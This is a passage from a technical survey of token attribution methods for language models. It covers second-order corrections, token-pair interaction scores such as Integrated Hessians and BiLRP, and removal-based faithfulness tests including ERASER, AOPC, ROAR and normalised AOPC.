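| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The correction helps in most cases, but on Pythia-410M it overshoots and doubles the error. To address this, one can divide the change into equal steps and make a new second-order estimate at each one. In theory, the error bound then falls with the square of the number of steps. This method resembles integrated gradients for a single component, but adds curvature at each step. With ten backward passes each, the two methods were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the second-order version did better on the other two.

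The expansion alone does not easily explain the remaining errors. By completeness, integrated gradients for one component should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but on Pythia-410M the error was 17.3 per cent with ten steps and 18.5 per cent with 35. Either the target changes too sharply for 35 steps to capture, or part of the measured error has another cause.

GIM, the modified gradient of Edin and colleagues, did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks by the same measure. This is expected, because GIM is aimed at the effect of removing several components together, and the test changes only one at a time.

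The results are better for a typical component than for the most influential ones. Across all attention heads of Gemma-2-2B, the correction reduced the median relative error from 7.4 to 0.8 per cent. Changing the whole vector at one position in the running sum is the case most like token attribution, and there the median error fell from 45 to 14 per cent on Pythia-410M and from 42 to 14 per cent on GPT-2. Setting attention heads to zero is the closest match to a removal test, and on the names task with GPT-2 the correction reduced the median error from 13 to 2 per cent.

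These figures may be too optimistic for tokens. An embedding enters before the first layer, so a change to it passes through the whole network. In GPT-2, the Hessian changed much faster along the patch in the first layer than in the middle layers, and the cases where the remainder exceeded its estimated bound were concentrated in the first layer. Gemma-2-2B showed no clear trend with depth.

Zhang and Wang also use curvature to decide which estimates to trust. Their reliability score divides the size of the correction by the size of the first-order estimate:

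R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇f·δ|).

In GPT-2, one head had the seventh-largest true effect on the names task but ranked 27th by the first-order estimate. Its score was 1.32, so the second-order correction was larger than the estimate, and applying it moved the head up to 12th. On Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate.

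Exact measurements offer an alternative to curvature. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that the errors in the estimates for many components on one prompt have the same sign. They measure a small sample of components exactly and shift the other estimates by the median error in the sample. They use the remaining computing time to measure the components with the largest estimated effects exactly. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. Their experiments cover neurons and attention heads. Applying the method to prompt tokens would mean removing a sample of them one at a time, and it would help only if their errors also tend to share a sign.

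## Curvature between pairs of tokens

A correction that treats each token separately leaves out the last term of the Taylor expansion, which covers pairs of tokens that change together. The effect of one word often depends on another. In a film review, "good" makes a positive verdict more likely, but less likely when it follows "not", so the slope for "good" depends on "not". The cross block *H_ij* of the Hessian describes this dependence.

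Suppose a model detects the phrase "not good" by computing *f*(*a*, *b*) = *ab*, where *a* and *b* are 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it is absent. With both words present, the output is 1. Removing either word costs 1, and removing both also costs 1, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect. The second derivative in *a* alone is zero, as is the one in *b* alone, but the cross derivative is 1. The expansion for removing both words, with steps of −1, is

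f(0, 0) = 1 − 1 − 1 + (−1)(−1) = 0.

The cross term accounts for the whole discrepancy. A score built only from own blocks gives both words zero, so it misses this kind of interaction. HETA's curvature estimator has this limitation, although Pramanik and colleagues describe the curvature term as capturing interactions. Attention contains many such products. If we ignore normalisation, the product of one token's query and another's key in the first layer is linear in each embedding, so all its curvature is in the cross block.

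We can also measure an interaction without derivatives, by running the model four times:

interaction = f(both) − f(without i) − f(without j) + f(without both).

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) describes this signed sum as a discrete second-order difference. For "not good" it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For the lawyer in Palm Coast, where either fact is enough, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A positive value means that the effect depends on having both tokens, and a negative value means that either can replace the other. A single Hessian has the same weakness as a single gradient. Its cross block at the prompt misses the lawyer's case because the function is flat when both facts are present.

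### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, respond as integrated gradients (IG) does, by averaging along a path from a reference input. The IG score of one input is itself a differentiable function of all the inputs, so they apply IG to it a second time. The result, Integrated Hessians, shows how much input *j* contributed to the score of input *i*. For two different inputs,

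Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ,

with the derivative taken at the point *x′* + *αβ*(*x* − *x′*). The formula for Γ_ii has an additional term with the first derivative, (*x_i* − *x′_i*) ∫∫ ∂*f*/∂*x_i* dα dβ. For text, we add up the entries that belong to each pair of tokens.

Each row of the resulting matrix sums to that input's IG score, and the whole matrix sums to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), because IG satisfies completeness.

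In the example *f* = *ab*, with zero as the reference, the cross derivative is 1 everywhere, so each cross entry is the integral of *αβ*, which is 1/4. The second derivative in *a* alone is zero, but the slope in *a* at the point (*αβ*, *αβ*) is *αβ*, so the additional term makes the entry for *a* alone 1/4 as well. The entry for *b* alone is the same by symmetry. The four entries sum to 1, the change in the output, and each row sums to 1/2, the IG score.

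Janizek and colleagues interpret a diagonal entry as an input's main effect, which is what remains of its attribution after subtracting its interactions. But neither word in this example has any effect alone, and half the total is still assigned to the diagonal. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) call this leakage in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. Their example is *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂², where *x*₂ has no effect when *x*₁ is 0. When both inputs are 1, Integrated Hessians gives *x*₂ a main effect of 4/9 and each of the two cross entries only 2/9.

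To fix this, they define the main effect of input *i* as its attribution score when *i* keeps its real value and everything else is masked. They then restore the other inputs and measure how much each one changes the score of *i*, using the Shapley value to average over the possible orders. For *ab* with IG scores, both main effects are 0 and both cross entries are 1/2. The rows still add up to the IG scores.

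The diagonal entries also depend heavily on the reference. Because *α* and *β* appear only as a product *t*, the double integral reduces to a single integral along IG's straight line. The first derivative has a weight of −ln *t*, which puts 33 per cent of the total weight on the first tenth of the path. Liu and colleagues found large gradients on the first few tokens of a prompt in this part of the path when the reference was all zeros, so those tokens could receive large main effects. The cross derivative has a weight of −*t* ln *t*, which is small near both ends of the path.

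Janizek and colleagues tried the method on a DistilBERT model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model rated "this movie was not bad" positive with 98.2 per cent confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler convolutional network rated the sentence negative with 97.6 per cent confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad". In "painfully funny", "painfully" had a negative IG score but a large positive interaction with "funny".

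In a review with several negative adjectives, the adjectives interacted positively with one another. As with the lawyer's two facts, each additional adjective has less effect than it would alone. It lowers the classifier's score by a smaller amount, which counts as a positive interaction. These examples were selected and come from a small classifier, and the tests against known interactions used simulated data instead of text.

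### What makes two texts similar

Pair scores are a natural fit for models that compare two texts, such as those that search engines use to match a query to a document. An encoder turns each text into a vector *e*, and the similarity score is the dot product

s = e(x)·e(x′) = Σ_m e_m(x) e_m(x′).

A similarity score depends on both texts, so we explain it with a matrix that has a row for each token of one text and a column for each token of the other.

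The dot product also makes the cross derivatives easy to compute. The two texts meet only at the end, so differentiating once with respect to each text gives

∂²s/∂x_i∂x′_j = Σ_m (∂e_m/∂x_i)(∂e_m/∂x′_j).

The right-hand side contains only first derivatives. But in next-token prediction, tokens interact in every attention layer, so the Hessian cross blocks for pairs of tokens require second derivatives of the network.

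*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner et al., 2020) starts from Hessian × Product, a score that multiplies each cross derivative by its two inputs. This is the same as computing gradient × input for every entry of the two vectors and combining the results. The paper's method, BiLRP, replaces gradient × input with layer-wise relevance propagation. With vectors of length *h*, either method takes 2*h* backward passes.

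One test of the scores used a small network that counts matching digits in two sequences of six, where the correct pairs are known. The squared cross derivative alone did no better than a score that ignored the network. Multiplying the derivative by the inputs and keeping the sign gave much better results, and BiLRP did better still. This agrees with the earlier distinction between the amount of curvature and a signed second-order effect.

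In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) adapted BiLRP to transformers using Ali and colleagues' rules for attention and normalisation. They trained BERT to count the nouns that two sentences share, so only pairs of identical nouns should matter. The average cosine similarity between the scores and the correct pairs was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.67 for comparing the tokens' embeddings, and 0.62 for Hessian × Product. Hessian × Product, which uses uncorrected derivatives, therefore did worse than comparing embeddings, which ignores most of the model.

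They then explained the similarity scores of 1,379 sentence pairs from a standard benchmark. In SBERT, a version of BERT trained for similarity, the most relevant token pairs were two nouns, a noun with the marker that ends a sentence, and a noun with a verb. In ordinary BERT with averaged token vectors, the two end markers formed the strongest pair. SBERT's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.85, compared with 0.47 for ordinary BERT. The weaker model's scores may depend partly on matching end markers, even though such matches carry no information about meaning.

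*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) averages each encoder's first derivatives along a path from a row of padding tokens to the real text, instead of changing the propagation rules, and then multiplies the two averaged matrices. The resulting pair scores add up to the four-run difference above, with whole texts in place of single tokens. The method also subtracts the padding's vector from every text vector, which sets the three terms that involve padding to zero, so the pair scores add up to the similarity itself.

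This guarantee requires retraining the model with the shifted vectors. The best adjusted model correlated with human ratings at 0.859, compared with 0.876 for the best ordinary model. The averages can also converge slowly. In the paper's best model, scores for the ninth layer's vectors were off by only 0.005 with 50 steps, but scores for the earliest layers had not begun to converge after 2,500 steps. The paper's explanations of similarity therefore mostly use intermediate vectors, which already mix information from several tokens.

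For one pair of sentences with a similarity of 0.82, the method linked "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other and matched "coffee" with "coffee". Nouns and verbs received the most attribution overall. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the top 5 per cent of token pairs added up to 77 per cent of the similarity on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Möller and colleagues had to include 78 per cent of the token pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5 points. The few pairs highlighted in a plot can therefore misrepresent the total, partly because many of the other pairs have negative scores. At layer 11, 38 per cent of all pair scores were below zero.

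*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to any differentiable model with two encoders, including models that match captions with images.

### From pairs back to tokens

The usual way to get one score per token is to add up its row. Vasileiou and Eberle did this for a removal test, in which they restored tokens in order of their summed scores and measured how quickly the text's vector approached its original value. BiLRP did best across their models and datasets, but the test used only the sums, so it does not show whether the scores for individual pairs were right.

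Adding up a row discards the token's partners, and positive and negative entries can cancel. Consider

f(a, b) = a + b − 2ab,

which is 1 when exactly one input is present and 0 when both or neither are. With both present and zero as the reference, Integrated Hessians gives each input a main effect of 1/2 and each cross entry −1/2. Both rows add up to zero, although removing either input would raise the output to 1. Janizek and colleagues use a network trained on the same task to show that IG cannot distinguish "both present" from "neither present", while the pair scores can.

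In Integrated Hessians, each token's row of pairwise scores always sums to its Integrated Gradients (IG) score, so computing the pairs doesn't help someone who only wants to rank tokens. Summing absolute values keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling, but the result no longer shows whether a token supports the prediction, and the total no longer matches the change in the output.

### Interactions in large language models

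The number of token pairs grows with the square of the prompt's length. A 20-token prompt has 190 pairs, and a 1,000-token prompt has 499,500. Measuring each interaction by removal would take about 500,000 runs of the model for the longer prompt.

Using derivatives takes fewer passes. A Hessian-vector product whose vector contains the step of token *j* and zeros elsewhere gives that token's cross terms with every other token. For a 1,000-token input, a full table at one point therefore takes 1,000 products. Janizek and colleagues found that about 50 points on the path were often enough, though some problems needed up to 300, so Integrated Hessians would take at least 50,000 products.

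Recent work on large language models has mostly used sampled removals instead. *SPEX* (2025) treats the output as a function of which parts of the input are present and uses a sparse Fourier transform to look for a small number of important combinations. If few combinations matter, the method can identify them from a sample of removal patterns without testing every pair separately. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), an earlier framework for computing interaction scores did not scale past about 20 features, while SPEX can handle about 1,000.

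Another approach describes the model with a list of AND interactions. Each interaction is a set of words with a numerical effect that counts only if all the words are present. In the "not good" example, the pair has an effect of 1 and each word alone has an effect of 0. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses such lists to study why small changes in wording alter a model's output. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) uses them to find interactions that two models share. The list is meant to reproduce the model's output for every way of masking the words. There are 1,024 masked prompts for 10 words and more than a million for 20.

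Baniecki and colleagues combine token removal with AttnLRP, a modified gradient method. They mask parts of a prompt, recompute the AttnLRP scores and measure how the presence of one token changes the score of another. With their sampling budget, explaining one token's score in a 100-token prompt takes 3,168 masked prompts.

Baniecki and colleagues applied this method to Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In a question about whether a recipe suits a vegan guest, AttnLRP alone ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest, and the pair scores also highlighted "honey" with "butter". The pair scores can differ by direction. In a radiology report, the presence of "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", but "pulmonary" lowered the score of "embolism". Repeated words sometimes had negative interactions, which they interpret as redundancy.

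The evidence comes from 21 prompts, in each of which people had marked two to four interacting pairs of tokens, so it mainly concerns plausibility. Baniecki and colleagues call the analysis a qualitative showcase and suggest inserting and deleting pairs to test whether the scores are faithful.

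## Testing a score by removing tokens

The usual way to test a score for single tokens is to delete or insert tokens and measure how the output changes. If the score is faithful, removing the tokens it ranks highest should change the output more than removing the same number of other tokens. We can test any ranking this way, including a random one, but the result depends on how many tokens we remove, what we replace them with and how the model responds to a damaged prompt.

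### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and removal curves

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the measures behind many of the results above. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability the model gives to its predicted class on text *x*, and let *r* be the set of top-scored tokens. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

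sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

Suppose a model is 95 per cent sure that a review is negative. Its confidence is 40 per cent without the top-scored words and 90 per cent with only those words, so comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good score has high comprehensiveness, because removing the chosen tokens lowers the model's confidence a lot, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those tokens lowers it little. For a language model, the log-probability of the next token can replace *m*.

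Both measures require a decision about how many tokens to remove. To avoid relying on one cut-off, we can remove the top token, then the top two, and so on, and average the changes. This average is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = (1/K) Σ_k [f(x) − f(x without the top k tokens)],

where *k* runs from 1 to *K*.

In "The capital of France is", suppose that removing "France" lowers the log-probability of "Paris" by 2.0, removing "capital" lowers it by 0.5, and removing both lowers it by 2.5. A ranking that puts "France" first has an AOPC of (2.0 + 2.5)/2 = 2.25, while one that puts "capital" first has an AOPC of (0.5 + 2.5)/2 = 1.5. A test that removed both tokens at once would give each ranking 2.5, but AOPC is higher for the ranking that puts the token with the larger effect first.

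In a long text, this reward almost disappears when we average over every token. With 98 more tokens that have no effect, the two averages become 2.495 and 2.48. DeYoung and colleagues instead remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. AOPC values from different papers are therefore often on different scales, even when the papers use the same model and texts.

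A deletion curve plots the target itself as tokens are removed, highest-scored first. A small area under this curve corresponds to a large AOPC. An insertion curve starts with all tokens removed and restores them in the same order, so it should rise quickly. Insertion passes through the same inputs as removing the least relevant tokens first, but in reverse. The tests of GIM measured sufficiency by removing tokens from the bottom of the ranking. This matches the *ERASER* definition at any one cut-off, since removing the bottom 80 per cent leaves the top 20 per cent.

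These numbers mean little without a comparison. DeYoung and colleagues ran the same test with random scores. On film reviews, a simple gradient score had a comprehensiveness of 0.142, compared with 0.058 for random scores. LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered versions of the text, reached 0.187. Attention weights matched the evidence that people had marked better than either method did, but they were less faithful than either by this measure, with a comprehensiveness of 0.129.

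### Ways to take a token out

The simplest way to remove a token is to delete it and close the gap. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) delete sentences, phrases and words, and measure how far the average log-probability of the original response falls. For models that return only text, they measure how similar the new response is to the original. Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves readable text, but deleting a word often does not. Any deletion also shifts every later token to an earlier position.

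Replacing a token with a mask keeps the other tokens in their positions, but decoder-only models usually have no mask token. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) used the mask token for BERT and similar models and the end-of-text token for GPT-2, which has neither a mask nor a padding token. The end-of-text token has its own meaning, so it is hardly a neutral replacement in the middle of a sentence. Setting the embedding to zero avoids choosing a replacement token, but gives the model a vector that doesn't correspond to any token.

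Another option is to put in a different word that fits. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, asked BERT which words could fill the gap and averaged the classifier's output over them:

p(y | x without i) = Σ_w p(w | rest of x) p(y | x with w at position i).

One of their examples is the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, as if the comma contributed to the positive rating. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977. Replacing it with "not" gives 0.457, but BERT assigns "not" a probability of only 0.002 there, so it has little weight in the average. Across 500 explanations, words that people had labelled as neutral received an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with padding.

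BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so averaging over all of them would take that many classifier runs for each position. Kim and colleagues keep only words with a probability above one in 100,000. ReAGent, a 2024 method for generative models, takes its replacements from another language model, RoBERTa. Huang and Chan note that this gives better replacements but adds computation.

Resampling also tests whether the model needs this word rather than another likely one, instead of whether it needs the word at all. If the context makes a word 95 per cent certain, the average still gives 95 per cent of the weight to the original sentence. The predicted probability can fall by at most 5 per cent of its value, even if the model could not answer without the word. In "The capital of France is", other countries could replace "France", but there are few alternatives to "of". Resampling would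 therefore give "of" a score near zero almost regardless of how the model uses it.

Removing a token also changes where later positions attend. Huang and Chan distinguish a test that recomputes the attention weights after the removal from one that keeps the original prompt's weights. The change in output includes the effect of the changed attention when the weights are recomputed, but mostly reflects the content the token supplied when they are fixed. Methods that treat attention weights as constants, such as CP-LRP, match the fixed-weight test more naturally.

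### Inputs unlike anything in training

The output can fall after removal because the model lost information it was using, or because it reacted badly to an unfamiliar input, as it may have done with the padding token in place of a comma. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this second effect can be. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7 per cent on ordinary photographs to 0.5 per cent after they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

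Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute scores for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-scored fraction of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training set.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test set.

If a score is good, removing the inputs it ranks highest should make the retrained networks much less accurate. To check the procedure, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and tested a ranking that put those four last. Accuracy fell early without retraining, which made the wrong ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until the informative inputs began to be removed. On real photographs, plain gradients and IG were no better than random scores.

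ROAR's main drawback is that it tests a retrained model instead of the original. If two inputs are copies of each other and the original model uses only the first, a retrained model can switch to the second when the first is removed. Accuracy then stays the same even though the score correctly identified what the original model used. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the retrained model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, a bird-shaped mask still gives the model information about the picture when every pixel of the bird is gone.

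*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports a further problem with ROAR. Blurring a score map before running ROAR can improve the result, even though blurring uses only the map and so cannot add information about the model. One kind of blur improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74.

The likely reason is that blurred maps remove pixels in connected patches. A model retrained on bird photographs with a random half of the pixels removed was 71 per cent accurate, compared with 28 per cent when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. The model can guess scattered pixels from their neighbours, but not the inside of a rectangle. These experiments used images, but words also help to predict their neighbours, so a score that selects whole phrases might have a similar advantage in text.

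Song and colleagues also prove with a small example that ROAR can score an uninformative map above an informative one. The inputs are two coin flips, and the label is the first flip. One map correctly marks the flip a model relies on, which may be either one. Another map always marks the first flip, regardless of the model. The second map gets the better ROAR result because removing the flip it marks always removes the label, even though the map contains no information about the model.

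Retraining a large language model for every method and every fraction of removed tokens would also take far too much computation. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) propose changing the original training so that the model is already trained to handle inputs with missing tokens. Researchers can then explain and test the same model. But only people who can train the model can do this, and the explanations apply to the model with the changed training, not to one already in use.

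One can accept the unfamiliar inputs and compare methods when each removes the same number of tokens, as *ERASER* does with random scores. This helps, but the removals may not do equal damage. Removing ten function words may break a passage's grammar more than removing ten nouns, and the resulting change in the model's prediction then counts in favour of the score used to choose the function words.

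### Evidence that appears twice

If two tokens are interchangeable, as in the example of the lawyer in Palm Coast, removing only one of them doesn't change the prediction, so a test that removes one token at a time makes both tokens look unimportant.

A removal curve does better, as long as the ranking puts the two copies next to each other. Let the output be max(*a*, *b*) + 0.3*c*, where *a* and *b* are the copies and all three inputs are 1. If the ranking puts the copies first, the cumulative falls in output are 0, 1 and 1.3, and the AOPC is their mean, 0.77. If it puts *c* first, the falls are 0.3, 0.3 and 1.3, and the AOPC is 0.63. If it puts *c* between the copies, the AOPC is only 0.53. A score that splits the credit between the copies, as IG does, therefore gets the best result here. It would get the worst result if the test stopped after one token, because removing one copy doesn't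 change the output.

For this reason, Hooker and colleagues recommend removing several different fractions, since a sudden drop at a large fraction can reveal a group of duplicates. Andreas Madsen and colleagues later developed a recursive version of ROAR for text, which recomputes the scores after each round of removal and retraining. If the retrained model has switched to a duplicate, the new scores may identify it. This version requires even more training, and its later scores describe the retrained models rather than the original.

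Some tests, such as sensitivity-*n*, are impossible to pass when evidence is redundant. Sensitivity-*n* requires the scores of any group of *n* tokens to add up to the effect of removing that group. Edin and colleagues point out that with two interchangeable inputs, each score would have to be 0 for *n* = 1, but the two scores would have to add up to 1 for *n* = 2. No method can satisfy both requirements, so a failure may be due more to the model than to the method.

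### Tests that resemble the methods they judge

A score can do well because it makes the same assumption as the test. Gradient × input and zero-reference IG, for example, have an advantage in a test that zeroes embeddings.

This problem occurs even in a linear model. Let *f* = 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ for two tokens with one-number embeddings of 1 and 2. With zero as the reference, their contributions are 3 and 4, so the second token ranks first. If the mask token has an embedding of −2, the contributions relative to the mask are 9 and 8, so the first token ranks first. Each score is exactly the drop in *f* when that token is replaced by the reference. Suppose a test removes the tokens in ranked order and averages the drop in *f* after one and two removals. If it zeroes embeddings, the zero-reference ranking scores 5.5 and the mask-reference ranking scores 5. If it inserts masks instead, the mask-reference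 ranking scores higher, 13 against 12.5.

This overlap is common. Edin and colleagues used the same replacement token as the reference for IG and to remove tokens in their test. Kim and colleagues used a deletion curve to compare input marginalisation with padding, and drew the replacement words from BERT, which input marginalisation also uses. Their method had the smaller area under the curve, 0.497 compared with 0.528, but part of that advantage may come from the shared model. Repeating a test with several kinds of removal is a reasonable safeguard. If a method leads only when the test uses its own reference, its lead mainly reflects the choice of reference.

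We can also search directly for the ranking with the highest AOPC. Edin and colleagues do this with beam search, adapting a 2022 method by Zhou and Shah. The search tries every token as the first to remove, keeps the few best choices, tries every remaining token as the second, and so on. Keeping five candidates at each step takes up to about 50,000 runs of the model for a 100-token text, or about a minute with BERT on a powerful graphics card. Because the search selects for AOPC, the resulting ranking scores at least as high on this test as almost any attribution method.

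According to Edin and colleagues, Zhou and Shah are among those who regard such metrics as attribution methods themselves. On this view, a high AOPC may show only that a score resembles the search. If we wanted only a high AOPC from an explanation, we could use the search's ranking and ignore the gradients. The search would also favor rankings that trigger odd reactions to damaged prompts, since it selects for large drops whatever their cause.

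A gradient score can be defended on the grounds that it is computed from one backward pass, without removing any tokens. If its ranking comes close to the best one, it has predicted the effects of removals that were not used to compute it. This defence is weaker for a method such as Grad-ELLM, whose settings were chosen using the same metrics.

### Why AOPC does not compare models

The search also shows how high AOPC can go for a particular model, and this limit varies a great deal. Edin and colleagues compare two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other. Because every input is 1, the weights are the exact contributions, so we know the right ranking for both models. Yet comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies more heavily on fewer inputs and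 its output falls sooner.

Interactions between inputs also change the limits. In another example from Edin and colleagues, the best possible comprehensiveness is 0.6 for a model that needs only one input from each of two pairs, and 0.925 for a model with the same weights that needs both inputs of a pair.

They found similar differences in trained classifiers. On short customer reviews from Yelp, the upper limit was about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and about 0.8 for one BERT model. An AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. They therefore propose a normalised version:

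NAOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit).

With a lower limit of zero, 0.25 becomes 0.83 for the RoBERTa model and 0.31 for the BERT model.

Normalisation often changed which model appeared to have more faithful explanations, but rarely changed which attribution method did best on a given model. For sufficiency on longer Yelp reviews, the rank correlation between the original and normalised results was 0.47 for models and 0.97 for methods. Edin and colleagues identified eleven studies that had compared models by their original AOPC, including some that claimed to have made models easier to explain. Those conclusions should be rechecked, but comparisons of methods on one model mostly remain valid. The evidence comes from BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 classifiers tested on texts much shorter than many current prompts.

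### From sentences to single words

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied whether different models respond to the same removals, a question that normalisation does not address. They had eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families read a passage and answer a question about it with "true" or "false". They removed one sentence at a time from the prompt, including its instructions, and recorded the change in the log-odds of "true" against "false". They then did the same with 10,000 single words.

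For each pair of models, the researchers computed the squared correlation between the changes, which is 1 if one model's changes are an exact linear function of the other's and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The median was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for words. Random variation does not explain the fall, because the five open models that the researchers ran themselves gave identical results on every run and their agreement fell just as much.

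To look for the cause, Chlenski and colleagues split each removal effect into a size and a direction. Let *z* be the model's final vector after normalisation, and let *v* be the difference between the unembedding vectors for "true" and "false". If a removal changes *z* by Δ*z*, then

change in log-odds = ‖Δz‖ ‖v‖ cos θ,

where *θ* is the angle between Δ*z* and *v*. The length of *v* is fixed for each model. A removal therefore has a large effect only if it moves the final vector a long way and if enough of that movement is towards one answer and away from the other. The table gives the median agreement between the five open models.

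| Quantity compared | Removing sentences | Removing words |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-odds | 0.399 | 0.165 |
| Size of the movement, ‖Δz‖ | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| Direction of the movement, cos θ | 0.201 | 0.019 |

When a word is removed, the models still agree moderately on how far the final vector moves, but they hardly agree on how closely the movement lines up with one answer or the other. Chlenski and colleagues attribute the fall in agreement almost entirely to direction, but agreement on the size of the movement also fell by more than a third. When they removed only sentences of the passage, agreement was 0.394 for the removal effects and 0.137 for direction, so models can agree much better on effects than on direction. This is probably because a few large effects dominate the first figure, while the second gives the many removals that barely move the vector as much weight as the others.

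Removing a sentence often takes out a fact that any model would need. Removing a word may leave the fact recoverable but break the sentence around it, and this may affect each model differently. The models may also rely on different words. The decomposition cannot separate these two explanations, because both would appear as disagreement about direction.

The words that matter most to an open model poorly predict those that matter most to a closed one. Sentences can be better predictors. When one sentence of the passage strongly supported Qwen 2.5 14B's answer, the most influential sentence for Qwen was also the most influential for GPT-4o 82 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent on the other prompts. Each removal effect is an exact measurement of one model's response, so low agreement between models does not make it wrong.

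### What a removal test can settle

A removal test can determine which of two rankings better predicts the effect of a given kind of removal, for a given model and set of prompts. If a method is said to predict that effect but does no better than random scores, the claim is false. The same result is little evidence against a gradient norm, which measures only sensitivity to tiny changes.

AOPC depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying the top score by a hundred doesn't change AOPC, so it cannot be used to check whether one token contributed twice as much as another. Soft-NC and Soft-NS do depend on the sizes of the scores, because they zero embeddings at random with probabilities set by the scores.

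The usual AOPC also favours signed scores. Suppose removing three tokens changes the log-probability by −2, +1.5 and −0.5, and the effects are additive. Ranking the tokens by signed score puts the second token last, because removing it raises the log-probability, and gives an AOPC of 1.83. Ranking them by the size of their effect puts that token second and gives 1.17, even though the sizes are exactly right. For unsigned scores, a fairer measure is the distance between the predicted distributions before and after removal, which counts changes in either direction.

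Prompts with a known answer avoid some of these problems. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence with an invented password in irrelevant text and asked the model for the password. They then measured how much of each method's total score went to the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question. The methods they tested, mainly on Llama 2 7B, included gradient norms and a form of gradient × input. Even in short prompts, the methods gave more than half of their total score to the irrelevant text. In prompts longer than about 2,000 tokens, several did little better than giving every token the same score.

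This test requires no removal, but it assumes that the irrelevant text has no influence on the answer, and checking that assumption requires removing the text. Its result can also differ from AOPC's for the same scores. If 50 relevant tokens score 10 each and 4,000 irrelevant ones score 0.2 each, only 38 per cent of the total falls on the relevant tokens. Yet every relevant token ranks above every irrelevant one, so the scores should do well on a removal test.

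## How gradient methods compare in removal tests

The removal tests Soft-NC and Soft-NS measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency, respectively, using the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Zhixue Zhao and Nikolaos Aletras introduced them in 2023, and the 2024 paper "ReAGent" adapted them to generative models.

### Zeroing tokens at random

Suppose a method gives each token a score *s_i* between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS, we keep each embedding with probability *s_i* and otherwise replace it with zeros, so high-scored tokens mostly stay. For Soft-NC, we keep each embedding with probability 1 − *s_i*, so high-scored tokens mostly disappear. We then compare the model's next-token distribution *p* on the full prompt with its distribution *q* on the damaged one, using the Hellinger distance:

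H(p, q) = (1/√2) · √( Σ_v (√p_v − √q_v)² ).

This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no possible token in common. Let *H_keep* be the distance after keeping tokens by score, *H_drop* the distance after dropping them by score, and *H_0* the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

Soft-NS = max(0, H_0 − H_keep) / H_0

Soft-NC = H_drop / H_0.

Higher is better for both. If *H_0* is 0.8, *H_keep* is 0.4 and *H_drop* is 0.6, Soft-NS is 0.5 and Soft-NC is 0.75.

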